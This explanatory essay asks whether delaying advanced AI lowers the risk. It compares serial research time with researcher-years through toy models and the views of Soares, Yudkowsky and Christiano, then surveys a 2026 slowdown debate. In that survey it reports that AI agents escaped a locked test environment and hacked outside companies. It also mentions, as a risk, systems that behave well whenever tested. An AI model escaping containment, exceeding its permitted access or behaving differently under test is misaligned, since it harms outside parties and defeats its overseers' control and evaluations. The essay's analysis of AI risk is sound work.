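# Does more time before advanced AI reduce the risk? Serial depth and the pace of alignment research

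## What an extra year before advanced AI could change

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of their employees worry that it will become too capable for anyone to understand or control. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to check that they do.

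A common argument for slowing down is that alignment research lags behind, and delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the risk by giving researchers more time to catch up. That may well be right, but the value of the extra year depends on what people get done in it, and on whether they could have done the same work sooner by hiring more people. An extra year also gives governments time to legislate and companies time to secure their systems, but the disagreement about whether anything else can substitute for time is about alignment research. Whether a slowdown is feasible or desirable is a separate question, since a delay could lower the risk and still do more harm than good overall.

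### Calendar time and researcher-years

Calendar time is the number of years before advanced AI arrives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls it "serial time". Researcher-years are the number of researchers multiplied by the years they work, so ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both add up to ten researcher-years. A funder can add researcher-years by hiring more people, but calendar time increases only if advanced AI arrives later.

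A hypothetical project with ten tasks shows why the distinction matters. Each task takes one person one year, and two people cannot share a task. Six of the tasks are independent, so anyone can do them at any time. The other four form a chain, because each needs the result of the one before.

The project takes one researcher ten years, two researchers five, and three researchers four. With three, one spends four years working along the chain while the other two finish the six independent tasks in three years. Having more than three researchers saves no more time, because the chain still takes four years.

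| Years before advanced AI | Tasks finished by 1 researcher | By 2 | By 3 | By 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The six independent tasks are parallel work, meaning many researchers can divide them up and do them at the same time. A project's serial depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, where each step has to wait for the previous one to end. The chain in this project gives it a serial depth of four.

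Suppose that advanced AI arrives in three years. By then, a team of three researchers will have finished nine of the ten tasks, and a team of seven thousand will have finished the same nine. Either team could complete the project with one more year, but not with any amount of extra money. By contrast, a single researcher with four years to work on the project could finish it with either six extra years or two new colleagues, and the colleagues are probably much easier to get.

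Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrated serial depth with a skyscraper in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project. Builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next. He argued that if avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, the pipeline may be so long that some people should start early, because adding more people in parallel at the end brings diminishing returns. Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed. The business examples he knew of ran to a couple of years at most, and he could not tell how far ahead the research would have to begin.

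That uncertainty remains. The toy project leaves it out by starting with a complete list of tasks, and nobody has such a list for alignment. A step that looks essential may turn out to be avoidable, and finishing one step may reveal three more. Serial depth is also a count of steps, so converting it to years requires knowing how long each step takes. If researchers could finish each step in a month, the same chain of four would take four months.

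### The shape of the benefit

People discussing delay often confuse the question of how researchers can divide the work with the question of how the risk changes as the work gets done.

Extra time before advanced AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe in two ways. If the benefit has a threshold, extra time makes no difference until the total reaches a required minimum. The risk then drops steeply, and any further time has no effect. If the benefit is gradual, each extra year lowers the risk somewhat, usually by less than the year before, as researchers use up the easier gains.

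In an illustrative case, three researchers work on the ten-task project, and the risk is 50 percent if they finish nothing and zero if they finish everything. If the tasks are parts of a single safeguard that works only when complete, the risk stays at 50 percent through the third year and falls to zero after the fourth. If each finished task instead removes five percentage points, the risk falls to 35 percent after one year, 20 after two, 5 after three and zero after four. The fourth year therefore reduces the risk by 50 points in the first case and 5 in the second, even though the people, the tasks and the chain are the same.

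Safety work that must be done in sequence can still reduce risk at every step, if each step is useful without the later ones. Other work may protect nobody until all of it is finished, yet not need to be done in sequence. If it consists of ten independent tasks, for example, a funder can pay ten researchers to complete them in a year. Calendar time is irreplaceable only when protection depends on finishing a sequence. To show that a short delay is worthless, one therefore has to establish both that the essential work must be done in sequence and that a partly finished sequence does little good.

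Suppose someone is sure that a delay must reach some minimum length to reduce the risk, and thinks that minimum is equally likely to be any whole number of years from one to twenty. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and disappears once the minimum is reached, each added year lowers this person's estimate by two and a half points, because each has a one-in-twenty chance of being the year that removes the risk. The estimate falls in a straight line even though the person expects the risk itself to drop all at once. A forecaster who expects a year of delay to cut the risk by a few points may therefore believe either that every year helps a little or that the risk drops suddenly at some unknown point.

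### The three main views

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, think alignment needs a minimum number of years because much of the essential work has to happen in sequence. They think a delay shorter than that minimum would leave the outcome about as bad as no delay.

Others think each extra year helps a little, because researchers make ordinary progress in whatever time they have, and that progress lowers the risk somewhat even if they never finish. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has argued along these lines.

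Others think that time just before advanced AI arrives is worth more than earlier time. People working at that point know better what they are dealing with and have more capable systems to study. Ord argued this about research aimed directly at a particular risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he expects great benefit from "an extra year or two".

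The belief that late years matter more is about when an extra year comes, so it is compatible with either curve. Someone who holds it can think that the benefit grows gradually, or that a minimum amount of time is needed and only late years count towards it.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. In 2026 the companies that build it joined the debate, and by early December they were discussing delays of between two weeks and a year or two. The value of a delay that short differs greatly under the three views. If alignment needs another ten years of work that must be done in sequence, an extra year achieves almost nothing unless more years follow. If each year helps a little, an extra year has some value, and the debate is about whether that outweighs the drawbacks of delay. If time is more valuable closer to the arrival of advanced AI, a year gained now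 could be worth several gained a decade ago.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives. They wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together. They did not ask for a pause,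 as The Decoder noted, and they agree on little beyond the request.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. He later said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He therefore wants time partly for defences outside the laboratory, which also require steps that must be done in sequence.

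OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on limits not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a delay would have no set length, because it would last until developers reached the milestone. But Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that its help with alignment will keep up, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs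 By 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, 2026).

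The announcement combines both kinds of time, in very unequal amounts. A hundred people working for six weeks amount to about eleven and a half researcher-years, more than the entire ten-task project needs, but six weeks is too short to complete even one of its one-year steps. A company that delays its own model also does not necessarily delay advanced AI, because a rival may get there first. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

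Some measures called slowdowns would not delay advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) distinguishes restrictions on what developers use to build models, such as computing power or automated research, from rules that make developers wait longer before releasing finished models. Delaying release gives testers more time with each model and may protect the public from a faulty product, but capabilities inside the companies keep growing at the same speed, so advanced AI arrives there on the same date.

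In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026), Mowshowitz objected that Amodei has to assume that good operational practice and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate. His objection is about standards of care, but it also applies to delay. If the remaining problems need long and difficult research, developers can use six weeks very well and still be nowhere near a solution.

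## The view that alignment needs a minimum number of years

An early version of this view appears in Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). ("FAI" is short for "friendly AI", his name at the time for advanced AI that is safe for humanity.) Yudkowsky thought economic growth would be good in a future without advanced AI. But if advanced AI is coming, he argued, growth probably lowers the chance that it will be safe, because growth speeds up its arrival more than it speeds up the research needed to make it safe.

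He thought the most likely cause of failure was the serial depth of that research. He expected an advanced AI to redesign itself, so its builders would need a theory of how it could do so without changing its goals. They might also fail to give it the right goals in the first place. He thought this work needed more mathematics than ordinary AI research and more new insights, which tend to depend on earlier ones. A developer who ignored safety could cobble together a powerful system from many separate pieces, and would get more out of raw computing power.

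If the world gets richer and pays for twice as many researchers of each kind, the people building unsafe AI finish much sooner, while those working on safe AI gain far less. Yudkowsky thought the rest of the AI field could make better use of the extra people than safety research could, even though growth also pays for more safety research and produces more geniuses who might do it. He would have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035. He did not recommend deliberately slowing the economy, since the effect would probably be very small and many ways of doing it are risky.

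In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai illustrated the deadline with a numerical example. In it, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does ten units of work on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. If the economy never grows, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35 years.

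Safety researchers finish 100 units by the deadline with or without growth, because they always do a tenth as much as the other side. Growth therefore leaves their total researcher-years unchanged but brings the deadline forward by about 65 years. Dai valued those years because 100 units is far short of 2,000, and something might happen over a century to change the odds. They matter in Yudkowsky's argument because a long chain of insights might fit into 100 years but not into 35.

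The premise about computing power seems to have held up. As *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues, the fastest route to more powerful systems is likely to remain one that sheds little light on how they work. It is less clear that AI research is so much easier to divide among people than safety research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that AI research may run into limits of its own. Economic growth is also a poor proxy for the speed of AI research. One commenter noted that a cold war between the United States and China could slow the economy while speeding up military research, and Yudkowsky agreed that research is a small enough part of the economy for such effects to dominate.

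Dai also doubted that the theory Yudkowsky wanted was strictly necessary. Even if researchers never worked out how an AI could redesign itself safely, they might find a general method for transferring goals from one system to another. The AI could then build a successor with an entirely new design and give it the same goals. In that case, researchers could avoid one of the longest sequences of dependent steps in Yudkowsky's picture.

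Christiano was more sceptical. He listed five things that all had to be true for growth to do harm in this way:

1. The future depends mainly on whether advanced AI is safe.
2. Advanced AI will come quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. Safety depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
4. The main difficulty in producing that theory is its serial depth.
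5. A little extra growth noticeably changes how much of the relevant AI work people do in parallel.

He would not give any of them more than a 50 percent chance, and he gave all five together less than 1 percent.

Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even an event that has already happened. He dismissed the second claim as irrelevant and gave odds of at least five to one on the first, two to one on the third and fourth together, and ten to one on the fifth. Converted to probabilities and multiplied, these minimum odds give about an even chance that all four claims hold. He wrote that even 80 years would not make him relax, and he saw no particular number of years at which the problem would go away. He was arguing that calendar time is scarce, without claiming to know of any minimum.

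### A floor of 25 years

In 2022, Soares described a model, which he called simplified, in which alignment takes a minimum number of years. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. In the model, aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, his term for roughly what is here called advanced AI) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, Soares thought, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 researcher-years come in four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them faster.

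The four long pieces have to be done in parallel. Done one after another, they would take a century, and the example Soares gives next would be hopeless. With one person on each, the whole project takes 25 years. Forty people are enough, because the other 36 can each complete five of the short pieces in that time.

Soares was arguing against people who make AI more capable and defend it by saying that their work advances alignment even more. Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away, and one of these people offers to get all 900 researcher-years of parallel work done in exchange for advanced AI coming two years sooner. If the field accepts, each of the four long pieces will be one year short at the new deadline, even though the field will have completed 996 of the 1,000 researcher-years it needs. Soares calls the loss of those two years a death sentence. If the field declines, forty people can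 finish everything with a year to spare.

The example's force depends on the number 26, which Soares does not dwell on. The same loss has no effect if advanced AI is much nearer or much further away.

| Years until advanced AI | Outcome | Years left after losing two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Work unfinished | 18 | Work unfinished |
| 26 | Work finished | 24 | Work unfinished |
| 40 | Work finished | 38 | Work finished |

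If alignment takes at least 25 years, losing two years makes the project fail only if advanced AI was otherwise 25 to 27 years away, and gaining two years lets it succeed only if advanced AI was otherwise 23 to 25 years away. Someone who took this model literally and expected advanced AI in ten years would need a delay of at least fifteen years, so gaining or losing two would not matter to them. This is why people who hold the view tend to ask for a long halt.

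It also looks like a problem for Soares, because he did not expect to have decades. He explains in a footnote that he thought advanced AI would probably come sooner, but expected that in a future that goes well, people would turn out to have had more time. If the work takes 25 years, the only futures worth planning for are those with at least 25 years before advanced AI, and in many of them the work may be finished only just in time.

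As an illustration, suppose advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. If alignment needs at least 25 years, the chance of getting them is about 7 percent, and losing two years cuts it to just under 6. That removes about a fifth of the chance of success, which makes Soares's alarm understandable, but it is a drop of less than one and a half percentage points. If the minimum were five years, the same loss would cut the chance of success from 59 percent to 48. Believing in a long minimum therefore makes a year more valuable relative to everything else a person could try to protect, but it reduces the number of percentage points that year adds to the chance of success.

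### Which work has to happen in sequence

Soares thought some alignment research could be done in parallel, unlike the four long pieces. His clearest example was a kind of psychology of AI. If researchers had good enough tools for looking inside a system, and the system was reasonably comprehensible to begin with, many people could study it at once and piece together what it was thinking. He doubted this would happen in practice, but he could imagine most of the total effort going into it.

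Soares's clearest example of work that must be done in sequence is theory: understanding what minds are, how they pursue goals, and which concepts are right for thinking about the problem. Most current research falls between this and work that can easily be divided among many people. As a rule of thumb, he said, work is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once, and harder to divide the more it depends on having a good theoretical framework.

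The rule does not divide whole fields neatly. One commenter pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, also has steps that must be done in order, since researchers have to find a workable way of reading a given type of model before others can build on it. Another commenter noted that prioritizing theory only makes sense if people know which theoretical questions matter, which they may learn from parallel work. Someone who starts a 25-year project before those observations are available may spend that time on the wrong question.

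Soares gives two reasons why theory should take so long, and they lead to different minimums. The first is that some ideas need a single person to think for years. He doubts anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without going away for a handful of years to rework the basic concepts. That gives a minimum of a few years for each big idea.

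The other reason is that progress may require new generations of researchers. In Soares's reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often grows up around ideas that are subtly wrong, and the people who developed those ideas rarely see past them. Their students learn enough from them to understand the problem and are young enough to look at it afresh, so they replace the old framework with a better one. If alignment has to go through that cycle three times, five years will not be enough, however many people join at the end. Three cycles in 25 years would leave about eight years for each, barely enough to train a student and let them do some work of their own. Soares called 25 years fast for this kind of change and said the figure reflected his optimism about what people can do in a hurry.

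Soares offers his impression of how mathematics and physics advanced, which historians would need to check. His argument also depends on what happens when one researcher replaces another. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, took nearly the opposite view in her 2013 reply to Yudkowsky. She treated replacement as a loss, because an experienced person leaves and a newcomer has to start from scratch.

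Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions and argued that economic growth should help the kind of work that is hard to divide. If the population stays about the same size, a richer economy lets each person get more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done between them. She mentions robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave researchers more time for research. For the researchers, this kind of growth is like slowing time down rather than speeding it up. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano similarly argued that if everything becomes 1 percent more efficient and people age at the same rate, everyone gets 1 percent more education over a lifetime.

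Dai's numbers illustrate the best case for Grace's reply. Over 36 years of 5 percent growth, the economy becomes about six times as large. If each researcher's speed grows in proportion, one person does as much sequential work in those 36 years as in a century of stagnation. Growth would then not shorten the chain of work, and one person could complete it in a single career.

But researchers' thinking probably doesn't speed up as much as the economy does. Saving time on commuting can't turn eight hours of thought a day into forty-eight. Computers have made calculations and experiments vastly faster, so Grace is right about research whose serial steps are of those kinds. Her reply is much weaker for the work Soares has in mind, where somebody has to become dissatisfied with a concept and find a better one. And if he is right that new concepts come from new people, squeezing a century of work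 into one career would leave out the new people the field needs to progress.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that Soares's examples all come from mathematics or theory, which is about as sequential as human work gets. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, and technology has advanced quickly in wartime. Someone defending Soares replied that this was no accident, because alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Engineers need to know what they are trying to build, and nobody could say, even in principle, what aligning advanced AI would involve. Once somebody works that out, many engineers could implement it and improve it in small steps.

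That answer narrows the claim by applying the minimum number of years to the initial search for a framework and allowing that much of the later work may go quickly. It also means that nobody can estimate the minimum from the amount of work left, because a field that lacks the framework could be two years or forty years from finding it.

### Whether researchers' efforts add up

In 2023 Soares added that researchers don't "stack", by which he meant that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers doesn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time.

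It seemed to Soares that whenever someone new had the vision and drive to make real headway on alignment, they started in a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky and Christiano gained nothing from each other's programmes, and John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy sped up neither of them. Soares guessed that good support staff and a few like-minded colleagues could perhaps double the speed of one such person. He had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to pursue the same direction together, and had failed.

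He didn't blame anyone for this. The space of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition they can follow through it, and those who do rarely share the same one. But it worried him, because it would mean that recruiting talented people does little to speed up a solution. In his crude version, every approach succeeds, but only after 30 years of work, so the field finishes 30 years after its first researcher began, no matter how many others join.

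Several readers replied that independent efforts still help, because the field needs only one of them to succeed. One proposed a model in which each approach could succeed at any time, with an average wait of 30 years. With ten approaches under way, the average wait for the first success would be three years, the same as if ten people had worked together perfectly.

Another reader thought the truth might combine the two, with each approach needing some minimum time before it could succeed. The table compares Soares's assumption and the first reader's with an illustrative mixture, in which each approach cannot succeed in the first 20 years and then takes another 10 on average.

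| Independent approaches | Each takes exactly 30 years | Each could succeed at any time | Each needs at least 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 3 | 30 years | 10 years | 23 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 21 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 4 months | 20 years |

Neither extreme is believable. If approaches could succeed at any time, a hundred researchers with a hundred different ideas would solve alignment in about four months, starting from nothing. If each took exactly 30 years, nobody could ever get lucky and finish early. In the mixed case, a few extra approaches save several years and the next ninety save about one. There is still a minimum time, but it is the length of the shortest workable route, which could be far below the average. Soares accepted part of this, writing that real routes differ in length, so adding people shortens the wait at least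 a little.

Most approaches may lead nowhere, however long anyone works on them. If so, extra researchers mainly raise the chance that somebody is working on a good one. If one approach in fifty works, a field that tries ten has an 18 percent chance of including at least one that works, and a field that tries a hundred has an 87 percent chance. The researchers on a working approach might still need 25 years. So someone who believes alignment needs a minimum number of years still has a good reason to hire more researchers, as long as they don't expect hiring to bring the finish date forward by much.

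The observation that researchers fail to stack rests on one person's impression of a handful of them, in a field that another commenter put at around 300 people. A reader with experience in academia guessed that two competent people interested in the same general topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an outlook, getting on well and making each other more productive. If that applies to every pair, a group of ten researchers, with 45 pairs, would most likely contain no match, while a group of 300, with nearly 45,000 pairs, should contain between 45 and 225. Researchers may therefore have failed to stack because the field was small, and the problem might fade as the field grows.

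Habits may also have played a part. A commenter complained that people in Soares's circles preferred inventing their own formal systems to reading other people's, and earned more approval for it. Universities discourage this, because journals are reluctant to publish work that ignores earlier research. If this habit was the problem, better incentives could fix some of it without extra calendar time.

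This observation is in some tension with the argument from generations. If researchers never used each other's results, a new generation would have nothing to build on and no reason to do better. Soares reconciles the two by saying that leading researchers rarely speed each other up while they are working, but later researchers learn from their achievements and failures. One reader made much the same point about newcomers, who can read about the abandoned approaches in a few weeks and start from a better place. Having more researchers therefore helps, but only those who arrive later, so the benefit takes calendar time to appear.

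### Whether success needs a full theory

Even if a complete theory of alignment takes 25 years, a shorter period is still useful if something less than the full theory lowers the risk. Several of Soares's critics thought he had assumed, without defending it, that only a complete theory would do so. One found his argument convincing if success means a comprehensive theory, but doubted that it applies if a "craft" of alignment is good enough for systems within some range of ability. Developers could then use those systems to help align the next ones, and might never need the whole theory at once.

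Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for an acceptable outcome. He has written that he would accept an advanced AI capable of a task that ends the danger if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he does not care what method achieves this. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety. He and Soares believe that meeting even this standard requires a much deeper understanding than anyone has now.

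Their reason is that methods which work on today's systems may stop working on much more capable ones. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point extend to many new situations but its good behaviour will not. He thinks most current alignment research barely addresses that problem, whereas a real theory of how minds pursue goals would solve much of it. If he is right, ten years of improving today's methods could leave the risk almost unchanged, and extra time would help much only beyond some minimum amount. If abilities instead grow smoothly, researchers can see their methods begin to fail and repair them while the damage is still small.

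The disagreement came up again in the comments on *PSA*, a post arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The post classes much of the AI safety community's work as helping only indirectly, and takes no position on whether that is good or bad. A commenter who claimed a deep understanding of the difficulties said it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that ordinary incremental progress doesn't help. The same commenter thought that most people underrate foundational research, and that there is a real chance other methods will fail if AI starts to improve very quickly. So someone can accept most of Soares's reasons for wanting theory and still reject the claim that nothing else counts.

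Another of Soares's critics used his style of reasoning to reach a different conclusion. Soares plans for the futures in which people get more time, because he thinks the others are lost. The critic agreed that humanity is probably doomed if alignment needs decades of conceptual work, and so preferred to plan for the futures in which Soares is wrong and people can solve the problem by testing and improving the systems they have. Both are looking for a future in which their work makes a difference. Soares's choice is better only if getting decades of extra time is more likely than alignment being easier than he thinks. In 2022 Soares himself expected people to have only "a handful of years if we're lucky" once an early form of AGI existed.

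## The view that each extra year helps a little

There are two different reasons to think that an extra year before advanced AI would lower the risk a little. One is that safety consists of many partial measures, so researchers who run out of time will still have reduced the risk. The other is that even if safety depends on a single achievement that takes a fixed number of years, as Soares thinks, nobody knows the number, so any extra year could be the one that lets researchers finish in time.

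### Safety as a collection of partial measures

In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), episode 62 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano said he had changed his mind about what alignment research had to achieve. Six years earlier, he had thought developers needed an AI that understood exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019, he thought it was mostly enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed and in control, and can correct its course later.

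That change makes unfinished work more useful. A nearly correct specification may be worthless if people get only one attempt at specifying what they want. But if they can keep correcting the AI, they only have to prevent the mistakes they couldn't notice or undo.

Christiano described a range of ways things could go well. In the best case, researchers work out on paper how to train an AI to do what people want before anyone builds a very powerful one. Failing that, they may be able to "wing it" by trying many methods, testing systems in exotic situations and finding workable approximations to human values. If that fails too, people would have to hold back from using AI widely until they became much smarter or better at coordinating. He gave even this last case more than a one-in-three chance of ending well. He thought restraint could partly make up for a lack of understanding, so progress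 on either one reduces how much of the other is needed.

His examples of useful research were also partial solutions. In adversarial training, an adversary looks for situations in which a system might fail catastrophically, and developers train the system to handle them. Verification is partly a response to the situations an adversary misses. It tries to establish that a system will behave acceptably across a whole range of situations. Interpretability gives researchers another way to catch a failure before it happens.

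Suppose the risk is 40 percent without safeguards, researchers finish one safeguard a year, and each safeguard prevents half of the disasters that would otherwise happen. The middle column of the table shows the risk if the safeguards fail independently. The last column assumes that half of the original disasters would get past every safeguard, perhaps because they involve systems that behave well whenever anyone tests them.

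| Safeguards finished | Risk if they fail independently | Risk if half of disasters get past all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 21.3% |

In the last column, the early years still help, but the risk never falls below 20 percent. Removing the rest would take something other than ordinary safety work, possibly the theory that Soares wants. A person can therefore expect the next two years of ordinary safety work to help a good deal and still think that half of the problem will remain until research crosses a threshold.

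Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) that a big question may break up neatly into smaller ones, but one of these may contain nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others helps very little. Counting finished safeguards or published papers could then badly mislead us about how much the risk has fallen.

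In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt considered fields with many separate problems, each worth solving on its own. He expected the total benefit in these fields to grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources people put in. If some problems are ten or a hundred times harder than others, and their difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of effort solves about the same number of additional problems. Researchers keep making progress, but each further batch takes twice as much effort as the one before.

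### What Christiano said about speed

Yudkowsky's case for more calendar time depends on safety research being harder to divide among people than other AI research. A forum answer cites Christiano's 2019 interview as a rejection of that claim, but the relevant part of the interview doesn't quite support this reading.

Wiblin asked Christiano whether speeding up everything in AI by 20 percent, including both safety and capabilities, would be good or bad. Christiano thought it wouldn't matter much for alignment. He expected it to mostly make everything happen sooner, with some side effects that are hard to reason about, and considered it roughly neutral for the long term. The main benefit he saw was to people living in the next hundred years.

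If safety research and capabilities research both go 20 percent faster, their relative timing stays the same, however serial either of them is. A chain of safety work that would have taken twelve years takes ten, and advanced AI that was twelve years away is now ten years away. Yudkowsky could agree with this, but he denies that money and extra people would speed up both kinds of research equally.

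Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano came closer to disputing that. He said the average piece of AI work contributes almost nothing, by definition, to getting alignment ahead, because adding a unit of all AI work brings everything forward by a unit. This assumes that extra work advances safety and capabilities by the same amount, which is the point at issue, and he didn't explain there why it should. He thought people who care about the long term should be choosy about their projects, while Kohli, as Wiblin summarized him, saw much less need for this.

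He also imagined a world with twice as many people working on AI, half of whom cared about making it go well for humanity in the long term. The main drawback would be less time to think about alignment. He still thought it sounded like a good trade, because a field where half the people cared about this would be much more likely to handle problems well. He would have liked it even better if the newcomers had gone straight into work on the long term.

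Soares considers a very similar bargain in his toy model and calls it a death sentence. Both he and Christiano count the lost time as a cost, but for Christiano it is one cost among several, and better people can outweigh it. This fits his view that the result depends on how well developers handle a long series of problems, many of which they will only meet along the way.

### A value for each doubling

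One commenter under Soares's post thought a key variable was the time between people understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and that technology reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter felt that each doubling of this interval could be worth something like 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. If the future either goes well or is lost, each doubling could raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

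The value of an extra year then depends on how long the interval already is. Going from one year to two doubles it. Going from two years to three gains about 0.3 to 0.6 percent, and going from ten to eleven gains only about 0.1 percent. Shortening the interval from ten years to eight would lose 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

These numbers are small for a catastrophe, and the commenter used them to make a point about priorities. Almost any research has some effect on when advanced AI arrives, but the commenter thought other effects often matter more, such as how the research changes the attitudes of the people who will build advanced AI. The figures are one person's impression, and the commenter gave no derivation for them.

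They also apply to only part of the time before advanced AI. Another commenter thought people may already understand the basic shape, which could be a very large language model trained with human feedback. If so, the interval has started, and any delay to superintelligence lengthens it. If the crucial idea is still missing, delaying both the idea and its consequences doesn't change the interval's length. A third commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of, unless the theory of intelligent agents advanced first. In that case, there is no interval to double.

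### A minimum that nobody knows

Now suppose Soares is right that the benefit of time has a threshold. Let T be the number of years before advanced AI arrives, and let F(T) be the probability that alignment needs T years or fewer. The chance of success is then F(T). With one more year it becomes F(T + 1), so the extra year is worth

F(T + 1) − F(T).

The gain from one extra year is F(T + 1) − F(T), the probability that the requirement is more than T years but no more than T + 1. The extra year has positive value whenever the requirement might fall in that range. For a delay of m years, the gain is F(T + m) − F(T).

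Suppose, for example, that the required time is between 1 and 100 years and is log-uniform, so it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. Then F(T) = ln T / ln 100.

| Years before advanced AI | Chance that this is enough | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15 points |
| 2 | 15% | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 35% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 50% | 2.1 points |
| 25 | 70% | 0.85 points |
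| 50 | 85% | 0.43 points |

Every doubling within the range adds about 15 points, whether it takes one more year or fifty.

Someone who holds these beliefs and expects advanced AI in five years thinks there is a 35 percent chance that five years is enough, a 61 percent chance that even six is too few, and a 4 percent chance that six is enough but five is not. They can consistently say that an extra year will almost certainly change nothing and that it raises the chance of having enough time by four percentage points. The threshold is a fact about the problem, but the chance rises gradually with each added year because they don't know where the threshold is.

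Someone who considers only their best guess of how long alignment research will take can wrongly conclude that going from five years to six is pointless. If their guess is 25 years, six still seems too few, and if it is three years, five already seems like enough.

Cotton-Barratt made the general argument about one-off problems, such as proving a famous conjecture or building a machine superintelligence, whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. For simplicity, he assumed that such a problem has a difficulty D, where spending D resources solves it completely and spending less achieves nothing. Because D is uncertain, the estimated chance of success rises gradually as more resources are spent, instead of jumping from zero to one at a known point.

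He argued that a person's beliefs about D, plotted on a logarithmic scale, will usually form a broad and fairly smooth hump, and that a flat line is a tolerable approximation to the middle of it. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The chance that one more unit of resources brings success is about 1/(z ln(y/x)), which halves each time z doubles. He called the approximation crude, but in his example it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He thought that could still be a substantial improvement on some estimates people were making.

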